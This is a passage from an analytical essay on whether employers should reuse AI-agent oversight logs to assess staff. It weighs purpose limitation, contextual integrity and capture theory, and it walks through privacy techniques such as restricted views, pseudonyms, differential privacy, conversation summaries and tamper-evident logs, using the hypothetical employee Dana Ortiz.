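Employers also want to know what they get for the money they spend on AI. In August 2026, SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported that the consultancy Accenture had asked its staff to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails because costs had risen so fast. SHRM also cited a survey in which only 18% of senior data and analytics leaders said their organisation got a high degree of measurable business value from AI. OpenAI treats the question as routine, suggesting that companies combine Codex usage figures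 with their existing engineering data and listing "power-user analysis" among the uses of the per-user figures.

The obvious objection is that token counts measure input. Dustin Snyder, a workforce consultant, told SHRM that companies shouldn't reward an input without knowing whether it is connected to an output. The language-learning company Duolingo made AI use a performance measure in its own right in 2025 but has since backed down, after employees complained that the measure encouraged using AI for its own sake.

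Supporters can accept this and still want the token counts, because nobody can calculate value for money without knowing the cost. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) also found that outputs using more tokens tend to have a higher estimated value. A large bill may therefore indicate valuable work, though the finding is an average across many users and comes from a company that sells tokens.

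The calculation works well enough for a whole team. Suppose Dana's team of 12 fixed 240 faults a month before it had agents, and now fixes 300 and spends $9,000 a month on the agents. Each of the 60 extra fixes costs $150, and the company can decide whether that is a good price. It should first look at several months and a comparison team, in case the faults got easier. Breaking the figure down by person would make it less reliable, because Dana may have taken the hardest faults.

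A few financial tasks do require a name. An administrator who wants to cancel unused paid accounts needs to know only who holds each account and when it was last used. Some companies also want to find their best users so that others can learn from them, but ranking staff by tokens is a poor way to identify them. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the employer-review site Glassdoor, told SHRM that companies learn little from a leaderboard and recommended competitions in which staff show their best ideas.

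A question about the budget can turn into a question about an individual employee. Emily Hartstone, who founded an AI governance company, told TechTarget that many employers rely on policies written years ago. Employers may now treat a policy that once covered security monitoring as permission to put behavioural scores into performance reviews.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

An employer can learn a lot from agent records without reporting on individuals, as Anthropic (2025) showed with its own staff. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also used what it calls a privacy-preserving tool to sort 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025 by task and rate their difficulty from 1 to 5.

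| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the task | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of agent actions without human input, on average | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session, on average | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share of sessions that built new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share of sessions on design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

These figures support a shared record better than most of the arguments for it do. The second row means that agents can handle longer jobs, which matters to someone studying productivity, and that they take twice as many actions before a person steps in, which matters to someone studying safety. Both researchers need the same number, and neither needs to know who was using the agent.

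Anthropic split the August results by team. The security team used 48.9% of its sessions to understand code, and the team that trains new models used 54.6% to build features. Team-level results protect individuals only if the teams are fairly large, since a manager with three staff could often guess whose habits the figures reflect. The tool also had to process what people typed, which is more intrusive than counting tokens, even if the published results are only percentages.

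The transcripts cannot show whether Anthropic's staff got more done, because the sampling method reveals only how the mix of tasks changed. To measure productivity, Anthropic relied mostly on its *Claude at Work Survey*. Staff estimated that they used Claude for 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. The survey's first question asked for the respondent's name, and Anthropic concedes that people may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because their answers were not anonymous.

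## The case for using oversight logs only for oversight

People who want to bar secondary use expect oversight logs to have the same problem as Anthropic's staff survey, because neither is anonymous. If Dana Ortiz knows that her manager will see what she asks an agent and how quickly she approves its requests, she has a reason to change what goes into the log. Supporters of the bar therefore argue that it protects safety as well as staff.

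Data protection authorities, privacy scholars and labour groups all support some version of this view, though they differ on how far to go. Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may not use personal data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. The Article 29 Working Party, a former body of European data protection authorities, called it an "essential first step" in applying data protection law. In 2023, the French data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million for monitoring workers through their handheld scanners. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* that nobody had designed the scanners for surveillance. The company repurposed them by collecting figures on how fast each one scanned.

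In October 2026, a coalition of research and labour organisations published a report on "bossware", its term for technology that monitors and manages workers. Víctor Sánchez, who runs one of the coalition's members, the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, discussed it with Lansing (2026) in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*. Sánchez said that "the purpose of these tools is to deskill" and complained that imperfect tools are often "treated as gospel". The coalition wants workers to be able to see and correct their data and appeal decisions, and it wants a ban on "intrusive and harmful" uses. These demands are not quite a ban on secondary use, because an employer that reused agent logs openly and let staff challenge the results might satisfy most of them.

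### Van der Lei's rule

The strict version comes from medicine. In 1991, the Dutch researcher Johan van der Lei proposed a first law of medical informatics, under which data may be "used only for the purpose for which they were collected". His reason, according to *Three controversies in health data science* (Peek and Rodrigues, 2018), was that people can easily misinterpret health data outside their original context.

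Van der Lei's thesis *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991) gives an example from billing. If a diagnosis has financial consequences, doctors may record it more or less often than they otherwise would, so counts of diagnoses in billing data may reflect financial incentives as well as disease.

Van der Lei also observed that a medical record mostly shows "what I did" and seldom "why I did it". In a small study, a specialist read one family doctor's records on five patients with high blood pressure and made 48 comments on the treatment. The family doctor thought more than half of the comments were relevant. When he did not, it was mainly because the specialist had misunderstood his intentions or reasoning.

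Anyone who judges Dana by her log could make the same mistake. Her three-second approval of the deletion looks careless, but she may have watched the agent work towards that command for a minute and already made up her mind.

Differences in people's habits also make records hard to compare. Peek and Rodrigues cite a study in which some doctors updated their patients' problem lists at 5% of visits and others at 60%, so anyone comparing the lists would partly be comparing the doctors' record-keeping. They also mention a case in which rounded times made it impossible to compare two emergency teams fairly. Similarly, two programmers can do identical work and leave very different logs if one types a single long instruction and the other types 20 short ones.

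These are good reasons for caution, but the rule goes further than they do. Scott, in *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, describes it as a normative principle, meaning that it tells people what they ought to do, and notes that others have questioned it. Peek and Rodrigues give an example of what a literal reading would forbid. Researchers linked the medical records of 10.9 million Australians to cancer and death registers, and found 24% more cancer among people who had been exposed to CT scans. Nobody had collected the records for that purpose. (Van der Lei's worry applies even here, since some patients may have had the scan because of symptoms of a cancer that nobody had yet found.)

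Van der Lei reused records himself when he built HyperCritic, a program that read family doctors' records and criticised their treatment of high blood pressure. Within that narrow field, in a test on 20 patients, the program agreed with the majority opinion more closely than any of the eight doctors who reviewed the same records. It sensibly never called a test unnecessary merely because the record gave no reason for it. His thesis asks for "utmost care" in reusing data and a check that they suit the new purpose, but it does not call for a ban.

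Supporters of a ban can reply that if one Australian's record was misleading, it hardly affected the result and did that person no harm. A performance review depends on one person's record, so that person suffers if it is misread. The doctors whose records van der Lei used had also agreed to the scrutiny, and he thanked them for their courage.

His remedy was a record that captures the doctor's reasoning in a form computers can read. For an agent log, that would mean keeping every prompt, or making Dana type a reason for each approval. Either change would make the log a fairer basis for judging her, but also much more intrusive.

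### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has a different objection, which would still apply if the log were perfectly accurate. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) explains that each setting has norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may reveal or ask about there, and norms of distribution, which govern who may pass that information on to whom. For example, patients are expected to discuss their physical condition with a doctor, but not their salary. A doctor who then told a patient's employer about the condition would break a norm of distribution, even though the patient had revealed it willingly.

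Dana told the agent, "I don't know this module." This was appropriate because an agent that knows this can explain more. Someone investigating why the invoices disappeared also has good reason to read it. But if the company sends the same sentence to the person who decides Dana's pay, it moves the information into a setting with different rules. Nissenbaum's theory can explain what is wrong with such secondary use, whereas a theory concerned only with collection cannot, because the company has collected nothing new.

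A notice in the staff handbook may not be enough to justify using the log for other purposes. *Ethical and methodological aspects of medical computer data bases and knowledge bases* would allow reuse on roughly this basis, since it calls for the consent of the people in a database, "patients as well as personnel", before anyone uses their information for another purpose. But Nissenbaum (2011), writing about websites in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, objected that the notice-and-consent model assumes that "individuals can understand all facts relevant to true choice" when they agree. The objection is stronger at work, because Dana cannot easily refuse without leaving her job, and her employer probably does not know yet what it will want from the log in two years.

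The theory is widely accepted. Even *The danger of contextual integrity*, a critical article, cites a survey of scientists' discussions of it that found "no dissenters". But agreeing with the theory does not settle the norms for agent logs, because the logs are so new. Managers have also always supervised work. A doctor who talks to a patient's employer takes information out of medicine altogether, while Dana's session stays inside the company that pays her to fix invoices. Her manager could already read her code and ask how she wrote it.

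Basing the norms on what people expect creates a further difficulty, because once enough employers rank staff by their agent logs, staff will expect it. Nissenbaum answers this in a passage from the later book *Privacy in Context*, which the American university network Internet2 reproduces. The passage argues that "force of habit and convention" is not enough for expectations to deserve protection, and that they must also support the moral and political principles that organise social life. Nissenbaum (2007) gives confidentiality in law and medicine as an example of such norms. Medical confidentiality has a clear purpose, since patients who fear exposure tell their doctors less. People who supervise agents may likewise become less candid when managers can read the log, and the case for confidentiality depends on whether they do.

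### Capture

The computer scientist Philip Agre gave a reason to think that they would. His *Surveillance and capture* contrasted two ways of thinking about privacy. In the surveillance model, people imagine a watcher, such as Big Brother or the secret police. In the capture model, people reorganise an activity so that a computer can track it as it happens. *Changing Places* (Agre, 2001) presented capture as a reconstruction of systems analysts' traditional methods. Capture doesn't require a sinister watcher. A clerk who must choose one of six codes for every phone call works differently from one who needn't, even if nobody ever reads the codes.

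Chappidi and colleagues set out Agre's five phases of capture, which fit the logging of an agent's approvals closely.

| Phase | What people do | How it applies to Dana's approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Study the work and choose its basic units | The company chooses the permission decision, meaning a request, an answer and a time. It leaves out other ways of supervising, such as rereading the changed file after lunch |
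| Articulation | Define how the units may combine, which Agre calls a "grammar of action" | A request leads to an approval or a refusal, and an approval covers one action or all later ones of that type. "Yes, but I'm not sure" is not an option |
| Imposition | Get everyone to work that way, through authority or machinery | The agent stops until Dana answers |
| Instrumentation | Set up ways to record the reorganised work | Each answer enters the log with Dana's name and the time |
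| Elaboration | Store, inspect and analyse the records, and merge them with others | The safety team looks for hasty approvals. Human resources may join the same rows to performance ratings |

Agre wrote that during instrumentation, people "begin, of necessity, to orient their activities towards the capture machinery" and its consequences for them in the institution.

Secondary use belongs to elaboration, the last of Agre's five phases, so the other four would go ahead even under the strictest bar. His theory is therefore partly an argument about logging itself, and someone fully persuaded by it might want shorter logs instead of better-protected ones. Supporters of a bar need the narrower claim that what happens to people during elaboration affects how much they adjust their behavior during instrumentation. This seems plausible. Dana has little reason to worry about a three-second approval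 if the worst result is a redesigned permission screen, but if the result is a lower rating, she has a reason to wait ten seconds before she clicks.

Agre did not discuss accountability or algorithms, but Chappidi and colleagues extended his theory to records that organisations keep for accountability. Their term, accountability capture, covers the changes that record-keeping causes in the work and the organisation, including unintended ones.

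They illustrate this with office attendance. An employer logs when staff badge into the building, and some staff learn to badge in, have a coffee and leave. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which may require recording when people leave as well. Each side adapts to the other, and the employer ends up recording more. A company that set a ten-second minimum for approvals could also end up recording more. Dana would wait ten seconds while reading her email, and the company might then want to know whether she was looking at the right window.

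### Protecting safety as well as workers

Dana could keep a lot out of the log without lying. She could use a personal account, or delete the invoices by hand instead of through an agent. She could also give standing approval to a whole class of commands, which would leave fewer decisions for anyone to time.

She could also stop admitting what she doesn't know. "I don't know this module" is the most embarrassing line in her session, but it is probably the most useful one to a safety reviewer, because it suggests that the person who approved the deletion didn't know enough to judge it. If a company punishes such admissions, its employees will soon appear confident in the log whether or not they are.

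Chappidi and colleagues describe other ways of shaping a record, including adjusting its timing, interpreting events sympathetically and leaving things out. Almost a quarter of the practitioners they surveyed had seen staff resist or evade record-keeping, but the survey also found that record-keeping made some people more careful. If Dana expects a question about her three-second approval, she may actually read the next command. Fear of consequences could improve supervision or only its appearance, and we can't tell from the theory of capture which effect is larger.

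One reason for a complete bar, rather than a promise to show managers only averages, is that companies can change their minds. Gelman and colleagues describe monitoring software at Barclays that first gave the bank's leaders anonymous figures and later let them track individuals. Dana would need to trust both her employer's promise and whoever is in charge of the log next year.

### Where a strict bar causes problems

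Suppose Dana is about to join a competitor and tells the agent to copy the customer database to her private account, and the agent does so. Under a literal bar on using oversight logs for anything but oversight, the company could use the log to study the agent's behaviour but not to act against Dana, which is hard to defend.

Gelman and colleagues argue that insider threats are the proper target of workplace surveillance. These are people with authorised access who harm the organisation, deliberately or by accident. They cite a figure from DTEX, which sells software for detecting such people, that 15% of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. DTEX benefits from a high number, but even a much lower one would justify some investigations. Gelman and colleagues don't want to monitor everything, however, and warn that too much surveillance produces so many alerts that security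 staff may miss the important ones. They also attribute 80% of unintentional insiders' harmful actions to human error, and frightened employees would try to hide their errors.

Supporters of a bar on other uses can accept an investigation that starts with an agent's harmful action and leads to a person. Chappidi and colleagues recognise that accountability often involves watching employees, and that this may be desirable in high-stakes work such as flying, where special rules protect safety data from some other uses. They suggest that organisations restrict the use of employee records for worker surveillance. This restriction would leave room for inquiries into a specific incident but rule out a search as broad as BT's.

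Banning other uses of the log also excludes commercial users who might help pay for it. Supporters of the ban could answer that supervision is part of the cost of using agents, and that a company that cannot afford to supervise an agent should not run it. But some American agencies fell behind on security logging even though it was compulsory, which shows that this principle does not guarantee funding. The finance department, at least, would not need the log, because it could use the AI provider's invoices and the separate usage reports.

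But those reports also include Dana's name. A company could restrict access to its oversight log, comply fully with the bar, and still rank her by how many tokens she uses. Employers have reportedly done something closer to this than to reading anyone's prompts. To protect staff, the bar would have to cover usage metrics too, which would make it a general rule about how employers may measure people who use AI. Labour groups might welcome that, but a safety team that only wants an accurate log has less reason to push for it.

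Oversight is also hard to separate from supervision. If a safety reviewer finds that Dana approves everything in three seconds, someone has to act, perhaps by retraining her or taking away her authority to approve deletions. Either step would protect the invoices, but it would feel like discipline to Dana, and her manager would notice.

Chappidi and colleagues use a model of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor must account for its conduct to a forum that can question it. In oversight, the company must account for what its agent did, while in supervision Dana must account for her work to her manager. Her approvals are part of both accounts, because checking the agent is part of her job.

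Supporters could instead limit which decisions the log can inform. Reviewers could use it to change the agent's settings and Dana's training or permissions, but nobody could use it to set her pay, rank her or select her for a layoff. Deliberate misuse would be an exception. Someone other than her manager would have to read the log and decide whether the exception applied, and a company of ten people may have nobody else who could do that.

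## The case for one record with restricted views

In a larger company, one group can keep the log while others use parts of it. Under the third position on secondary use, the company records everything once and gives each group a restricted view, which is an extract made for one purpose and open only to certain people. Supporters agree that whoever supervises agents needs a detailed record that includes data about people, but they don't think finance or Dana Ortiz's manager needs the same record.

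Shi and DiFranzo call restricted views of one record "purpose-limited views from a common action record." They reason that a full trace can expose private information, while a short summary can leave out the evidence someone needs to dispute a decision. Every view would carry the original action's identifier, so explanations to different people would all refer to the same event. They have not built such a system, and only nine of the 63 documents they reviewed dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance, so they had few examples to learn from.

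The table applies the idea to Dana's session, with invented retention periods.

| Who reads it | What they get | Employee's name | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reviewer | Risky commands, the decisions on them and the prompts that led to them | Replaced by a code | One year |
| Incident investigator | The full trace of the sessions involved | Yes, on request | Until the inquiry closes |
| Finance | Tokens per department | No | Two years |
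| Team that manages AI adoption | Topics and totals for large groups | No | Two years |
| Dana | Her own sessions, and who has opened them | Her own | As long as the record exists |
| Customer whose invoice disappeared | What happened to the invoice, who is responsible and how to complain | No | Until the time limit for complaints |

Dana's manager would get the same group totals as the adoption team.

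### Roles, pseudonyms and deletion dates

The simplest way to make such views is role-based access. The company lists the roles that require access to the log, decides which rows and columns people in each role may read, and assigns employees to the roles. When a finance analyst opens the log, the software checks the analyst's role and returns token totals without prompts or names. Microsoft does something similar with the usage reports for its office software, including Copilot. People in two of the roles that can open the reports see no details about individual users. Role-based access gives little protection if one person holds several roles, as often happens in a small company.

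A safety reviewer needs to follow one person over time but seldom needs to know who that person is. Software can therefore replace Dana's email address with a pseudonym, such as U-4821, as each event arrives. The reviewer can still see that U-4821 approved a deletion in three seconds and usually takes 40. This provides the personal history that supporters of reuse rightly want, without the name. The list that matches pseudonyms to people is encrypted and stored separately, and the reviewer has to ask for Dana's name if someone needs to talk to her.

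The company can split the key to that list so that no one person can open it. In the usual method, the key is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The head of security, the data protection officer and a staff representative each receive a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can combine their points to work out the line and the key, but a single point fits every possible key equally well.

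This idea predates AI agents. *Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung* (Flegel, Raabe and Wacker, 2009) proposed using pseudonyms in the logs that companies use to detect intruders and fraud, partly to protect staff from unlawful monitoring of their performance and behaviour.

Even under a pseudonym, the rest of the record may identify the person. Dana's colleagues know who was fixing the Swiss invoices that morning, and once they recognise that session, they can tell that everything else under U-4821 is hers. The company could limit the exposure to a week of work by changing her code every week, but the reviewer would then have only a week of history, which may be too little to show whether a three-second approval is normal for her.

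Deletion dates can differ too. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting them by type of action and preserving selected records when a dispute begins. For example, a company might delete records of file reads after 30 days and keep records of approved deletions for a year. If a customer complains about a missing invoice, an administrator puts a hold on the related record so that it isn't deleted on schedule.

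A hold cannot recover records that have already been deleted. The 26 Meta employees sued almost eight weeks after the layoffs began, so a 30-day limit without a hold would have erased every prompt that managers typed before the layoffs. The company should keep consequential records for longer than people typically need to discover the harm and complain.

### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

Finance and the adoption team mostly want totals. A common safeguard is to publish totals only for groups that reach a minimum size, such as the five licence holders required in GitHub's *Copilot Metrics API Organization Team Metrics* (2024). This safeguard can fail even when every published group meets the minimum.

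Suppose Ben is on a support team of six, and the other five also form an on-call group. The company publishes one month's figures for both.

| Group | People | Sessions | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support team | 6 | 1,200 | 200 |
| On-call group, without Ben | 5 | 1,090 | 218 |
| Difference | 1 | 110 | 110 |

Anyone who can subtract now knows that Ben logged 110 sessions, about half as many as his colleagues. Publishing only the averages would not help, because multiplying each average by the number of people gives the totals back. Such overlaps are ordinary. GitHub's *Team-level Copilot usage metrics now available via API* (2026) explains that a user who belongs to several teams counts towards each team's total. (GitHub's administrators don't need to subtract anything, since they also get a report on each user.)

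A minimum group size also doesn't protect individuals' privacy when everyone in the group behaves alike. A report that all six people approve deletions within five seconds reveals what each of them does.

One remedy is suppression, which means withholding some figures. The software compares each new group with the groups whose figures it has already published, and withholds the new figure if the group differs from any of them by fewer than five people. The support team's total stays exact, but the on-call group gets no figure, even if its leader has a good reason to want one.

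Comparing groups in pairs is not enough, however. If a department of 14 people has teams of six, five and three, and the software hides only the team of three, a reader can work out that team's figures by subtracting the other two teams from the department's total. The software has to hide a second team as well, and it has to hide more with every extra way of dividing up the staff.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges this problem in usage data that the company released. In its example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must have been high. Anthropic doesn't count such an inference as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. That standard is reasonable for 100 strangers, but in a six-person team the last person is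 nearly always identifiable.

The other remedy is to add random noise to each total before publishing it. Differential privacy, the formal version of this, limits how much adding or removing one person's records can change the probability of any published result. A number usually written as ε sets the limit. At ε = 1, one person's records can make a result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely.

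To apply this to Ben's team, the company first caps what each person can contribute, say at 300 sessions a month. A standard method then adds or subtracts a random amount whose average size is the cap divided by ε, which here is 300 sessions. Subtracting one noisy total from the other would give a figure for Ben that is wrong by 450 sessions on average, too inaccurate for his manager to use. But the team's total of 1,200 would also be wrong by 300 on average, or 25%. In a company of 3,000 people who logged 600,000 sessions, the same noise would cause an average error of 0.05%.

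If the company chose less noise, with an average error of 20 sessions, the team's total would be within 2% of the truth on average. Ben's figure would be wrong by only 30 sessions on average, and he would still look like a light user. No noise level gives an accurate total for six people and also hides one of them.

The software must also draw the noise once and store it. If it drew new noise every time someone opened the dashboard, a manager could open it 100 times, average the results and cut the error to about a tenth.

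### Summaries of what people ask

Counts do not show the adoption team what staff use agents for, and reading the prompts would expose the people who wrote them. AI companies face the same problem with their customers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for summarising conversations with Claude without having people read them.

In Clio, a model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. Software then groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings and discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, again without private details, and another check removes descriptions that still contain some. Dana's session might appear under "Fix tax errors in billing software", with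 no mention of the Swiss invoices or of her not knowing the module.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio sorted 94% into the right broad category. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so expense is a weak reason to give managers the raw text instead.

Anthropic also runs Clio for safety work, where it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check and lets authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. This helped staff find networks of accounts that were producing spam together, even though no single conversation broke the rules. It is a working example of the middle position, because researchers and safety staff use the same kind of record but see very different amounts of it. It differs from workplace surveillance,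 though, because the people in the record are customers and Anthropic does not decide their pay.

A summary cannot replace the full record. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. A summary would group Dana's deletion with routine billing fixes, and reviewers would miss it.

The summaries can also be wrong in ways that readers cannot check. In 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR design studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that conversations can end up in misleading categories if a question is badly worded, and the errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The company removed one question from Oxford's results for this reason.

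Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. An employer who asked what each user had misunderstood would get a list of misunderstandings even from sessions that had none. Letting the model answer "nothing notable" reduces this problem.

Opinions differ on how private the summaries are. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the data that Anthropic planned to release, and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an attack on a local copy of Clio could extract private facts despite its layers of protection, and argues that only formal guarantees are adequate. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile.

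Neither finding transfers easily to an office. Anthropic's privacy analysis assumes an outsider who has only public information. It also relies on each study using a new random sample from a different period, and Anthropic says it would reconsider if it studied the same people over time. A staff dashboard would track the same people over time, and its readers would have non-public information, such as who had been on holiday and who had just taken over the invoices.

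Google researchers have built a similar system with a formal privacy guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy to group conversations and to choose the keywords that describe each group. *SHIP* (2026), which compares several such systems, explains that Urania adds noise to each keyword's count before picking the most common ones. A word that only Dana used would therefore be very unlikely to appear. Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) points out that this protection does not depend on a model removing every private detail.

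The same study reports that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those made without the guarantee. The evaluators were language models, not people, but the result suggests that the loss of quality can be small, probably only when there are a great many conversations. A team of 12 would have the same trouble with noise as Ben's team of six.

### A log that shows tampering, and a log of its readers

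Everyone who uses a view depends on the full record behind it, so they need to know that nobody has changed that record. A company can make changes visible with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

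In a chained log, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint. If H is the hash function, the chain begins:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If someone changes Dana's three-second wait to 30 seconds, the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later one, because each depends on the one before. Removing an entry from the middle causes the same mismatch in the entries after it.

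A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint in moments, so the company has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, perhaps every hour. The outsider learns nothing about Dana from the fingerprint, which is a string of random-looking characters, but can later use it to show that the log has changed. The outsider can also tell whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log, but only entries made before the last fingerprint was sent.

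Kainan and Hershman's proposed standard also uses fingerprints, listing one for each session log in a signed statement about the finished code. They note that the signature does not prevent deletion, and neither does a chain. An auditor would learn that an entry was missing but could not recover it.

A company can delete prompts on schedule without breaking the chain if it stores each prompt separately and puts only the prompt's fingerprint in the chain. It calculates the fingerprint from the prompt plus a long random number. When the deletion date arrives, the company erases both the prompt and the random number, and can still verify the chain. If the fingerprint were calculated from the prompt alone, a reader could test guesses at a short prompt until one matched.

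The chain protects only the records entered in it. It cannot show work that no recorder captured, and it preserves any false report from the agent's software unchanged.

It also does nothing about people who only read the log, so the company needs a second log that records who opened which view, when, what they searched for and what reason they gave. If Dana's manager somehow looked up U-4821 a week before her annual review, the search would appear there. Someone has to check these entries, though software can flag the obvious cases, such as access by someone with no open inquiry.

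The company could also tell Dana herself when an investigator opens her session. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a tool with a similar notice. It looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers without reading content, and when it finds one, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge, so that nobody is observed in secret. The company could delay Dana's notice if an immediate warning would spoil an inquiry into theft.

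None of this stops a lawful reader from misusing what they learn. An investigator with the right to see Dana's session will read "I don't know this module" and may repeat it to her manager. The chain would still be intact, and the access log would show only a legitimate visit.

### Who can lift the restrictions

The main objection to the middle position is that the employer decides who gets which role, how large a group must be and who holds the keys, and can change any of these decisions. The objection also applies to a strict bar, but it is stronger against restricted views because the full record, with names and prompts, already exists.

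Since September 2021, Microsoft has hidden users' names in its usage reports by default to help companies comply with local privacy laws. A global administrator can reveal the names by changing one setting, and the change takes effect within minutes. On its support page, Microsoft describes the hidden names as an issue to "fix". Microsoft records the change in its audit log, but that helps Dana only if someone on her side can read the log. Employers do change their minds, as Barclays did when it moved from anonymous figures to tracking individuals.

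One reply is that an independent firm or trustee could hold the full record, or only the key to the names, and release what the agreed rules allow. Anthropic's research programme worked somewhat like this. The raw conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers, its staff reviewed every group description before sharing it, and the outside researchers never saw the conversations. But in that case the company held the data and outsiders wanted it, whereas here the employer needs to be restrained.

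Custody is also slow. Anthropic found its programme resource-intensive even with only three research partners. A security team facing an agent that is deleting files cannot wait days for a name. The trustee could release names at once in an emergency and review the request afterwards. A more serious weakness is that the log begins on the employer's computers, so the employer could copy it before the trustee receives anything.

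A second reply is to require consent from a works council, an elected body of employees that in some countries has a legal say over workplace monitoring. The council could approve the list of views and hold one of the points needed to recover the key. Lifting a restriction would then need the agreement of people it would harm. But many employees have no works council, and a council without technical advice might approve a minimum group size of five without realizing that subtracting one group's total from another's can reveal one person's data.

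The third reply is to penalise misuse. A manager could lose their job for looking someone up without a reason, and a regulator could fine the company, as the French authority fined Amazon over its scanners. Penalties can also apply to an employer that secretly copies the log, which a trustee or works council can't easily prevent. But they deter only employers who expect to be caught, so the access log needs the same protection as the main one. That means depositing its fingerprints outside the company and having it read by someone who doesn't report to the managers it names.

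## Whether secondary use changes what is logged and how truthfully

Restricted views and penalties are worthwhile only if people treat a log differently when they expect their managers to see it. Supporters of a ban on secondary use predict that Dana Ortiz would hide her doubts and inflate her numbers, while supporters of sharing predict that logs would be better kept if more people read them. No published study appears to have tested either prediction on the logs of AI agents. The available evidence is about record-keeping in general and token counts, which are not quite the same as agent logs.

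### What 100 practitioners reported

Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They started with 400 working professionals who had experience in software development, screened them for experience with algorithmic systems, and stopped once 100 had completed the full survey. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less. The questions, mostly multiple choice with room for comments, covered what records their organisations kept, why, and what had changed as a result.

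| Answer | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| The organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
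| Employees tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it | 23% |
| Reuse of the data is a concern | 18% |

Nearly half of these organisations use the records to monitor staff, yet fewer than a fifth of respondents worry about reuse. Chappidi and colleagues suspect that organisations haven't thought enough about its effects. Concern may also be low because many respondents build or run these systems, and the people whose work the systems record might answer differently.

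One respondent had seen "people performing mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements", then changing it back after the audit. (KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the figures an organisation uses as targets.) The record was therefore false when the auditors examined it, but true when colleagues used it during the rest of the year. This shows that some people will falsify records to meet a target, though it would be harder to do with an agent's log, because software writes the entries as events happen.

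Of the 58 respondents who saw changes in their organisation, 50 thought them positive. But some employees became "less active with their work", and one respondent attributed this to an "Orwellian feeling".

The survey can't show how common any of this is, because respondents were reporting on colleagues, who may have hidden their evasion well. More respondents reported evasion of the records than reported any change in behaviour, even though evasion is a change in behaviour. They probably understood the two questions differently.

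The published percentages cover the whole sample, so they don't show whether evasion was more common in the 47 organisations that used records to monitor staff. Chappidi and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could check. With only 100 people, the two rates would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even a difference that large wouldn't show that monitoring caused the evasion, because strict employers might both monitor staff more and provoke more evasion for other reasons.

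### Which fields the company records

Secondary use can also influence what a company decides to log before any work is done. Someone who manages staff or budgets needs different details from someone investigating deleted invoices.

| | Managing staff and budgets | Investigating the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who ran the session | Who approved the deletion, and whether they had the authority to |
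| Action | Number of edits and accepted lines | The exact command and the invoices it removed |
| Time | Active hours per week | The order of events, to the second |
| Rules | Rarely needed | Which policy or standing permission applied that day |
| Result | Whether the agent finished the task | Whether anyone checked the result and could reverse it |

Logs tend to be weakest on rules and authority. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces "serve debugging before answerability". Only 17 of their 63 documents clearly described the limits of an agent's authority, fewer than half the number that clearly described traces. In their example, a tool history shows that an agent sent a message, but not who authorised the recipient or which policy permitted it. Dana's log has the same gap, because it records her approval but not whether a programmer new to the invoicing system was allowed to give it.

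One person did the coding behind this finding, and 46 of the 63 documents were research papers, mostly written to find out why an agent had failed at a task. The finding is therefore not evidence against staff analytics, but it does suggest that a log comes to suit whoever uses it first. If managers were the main users, the policy field might be missing for the same reason, since usage dashboards work without it.

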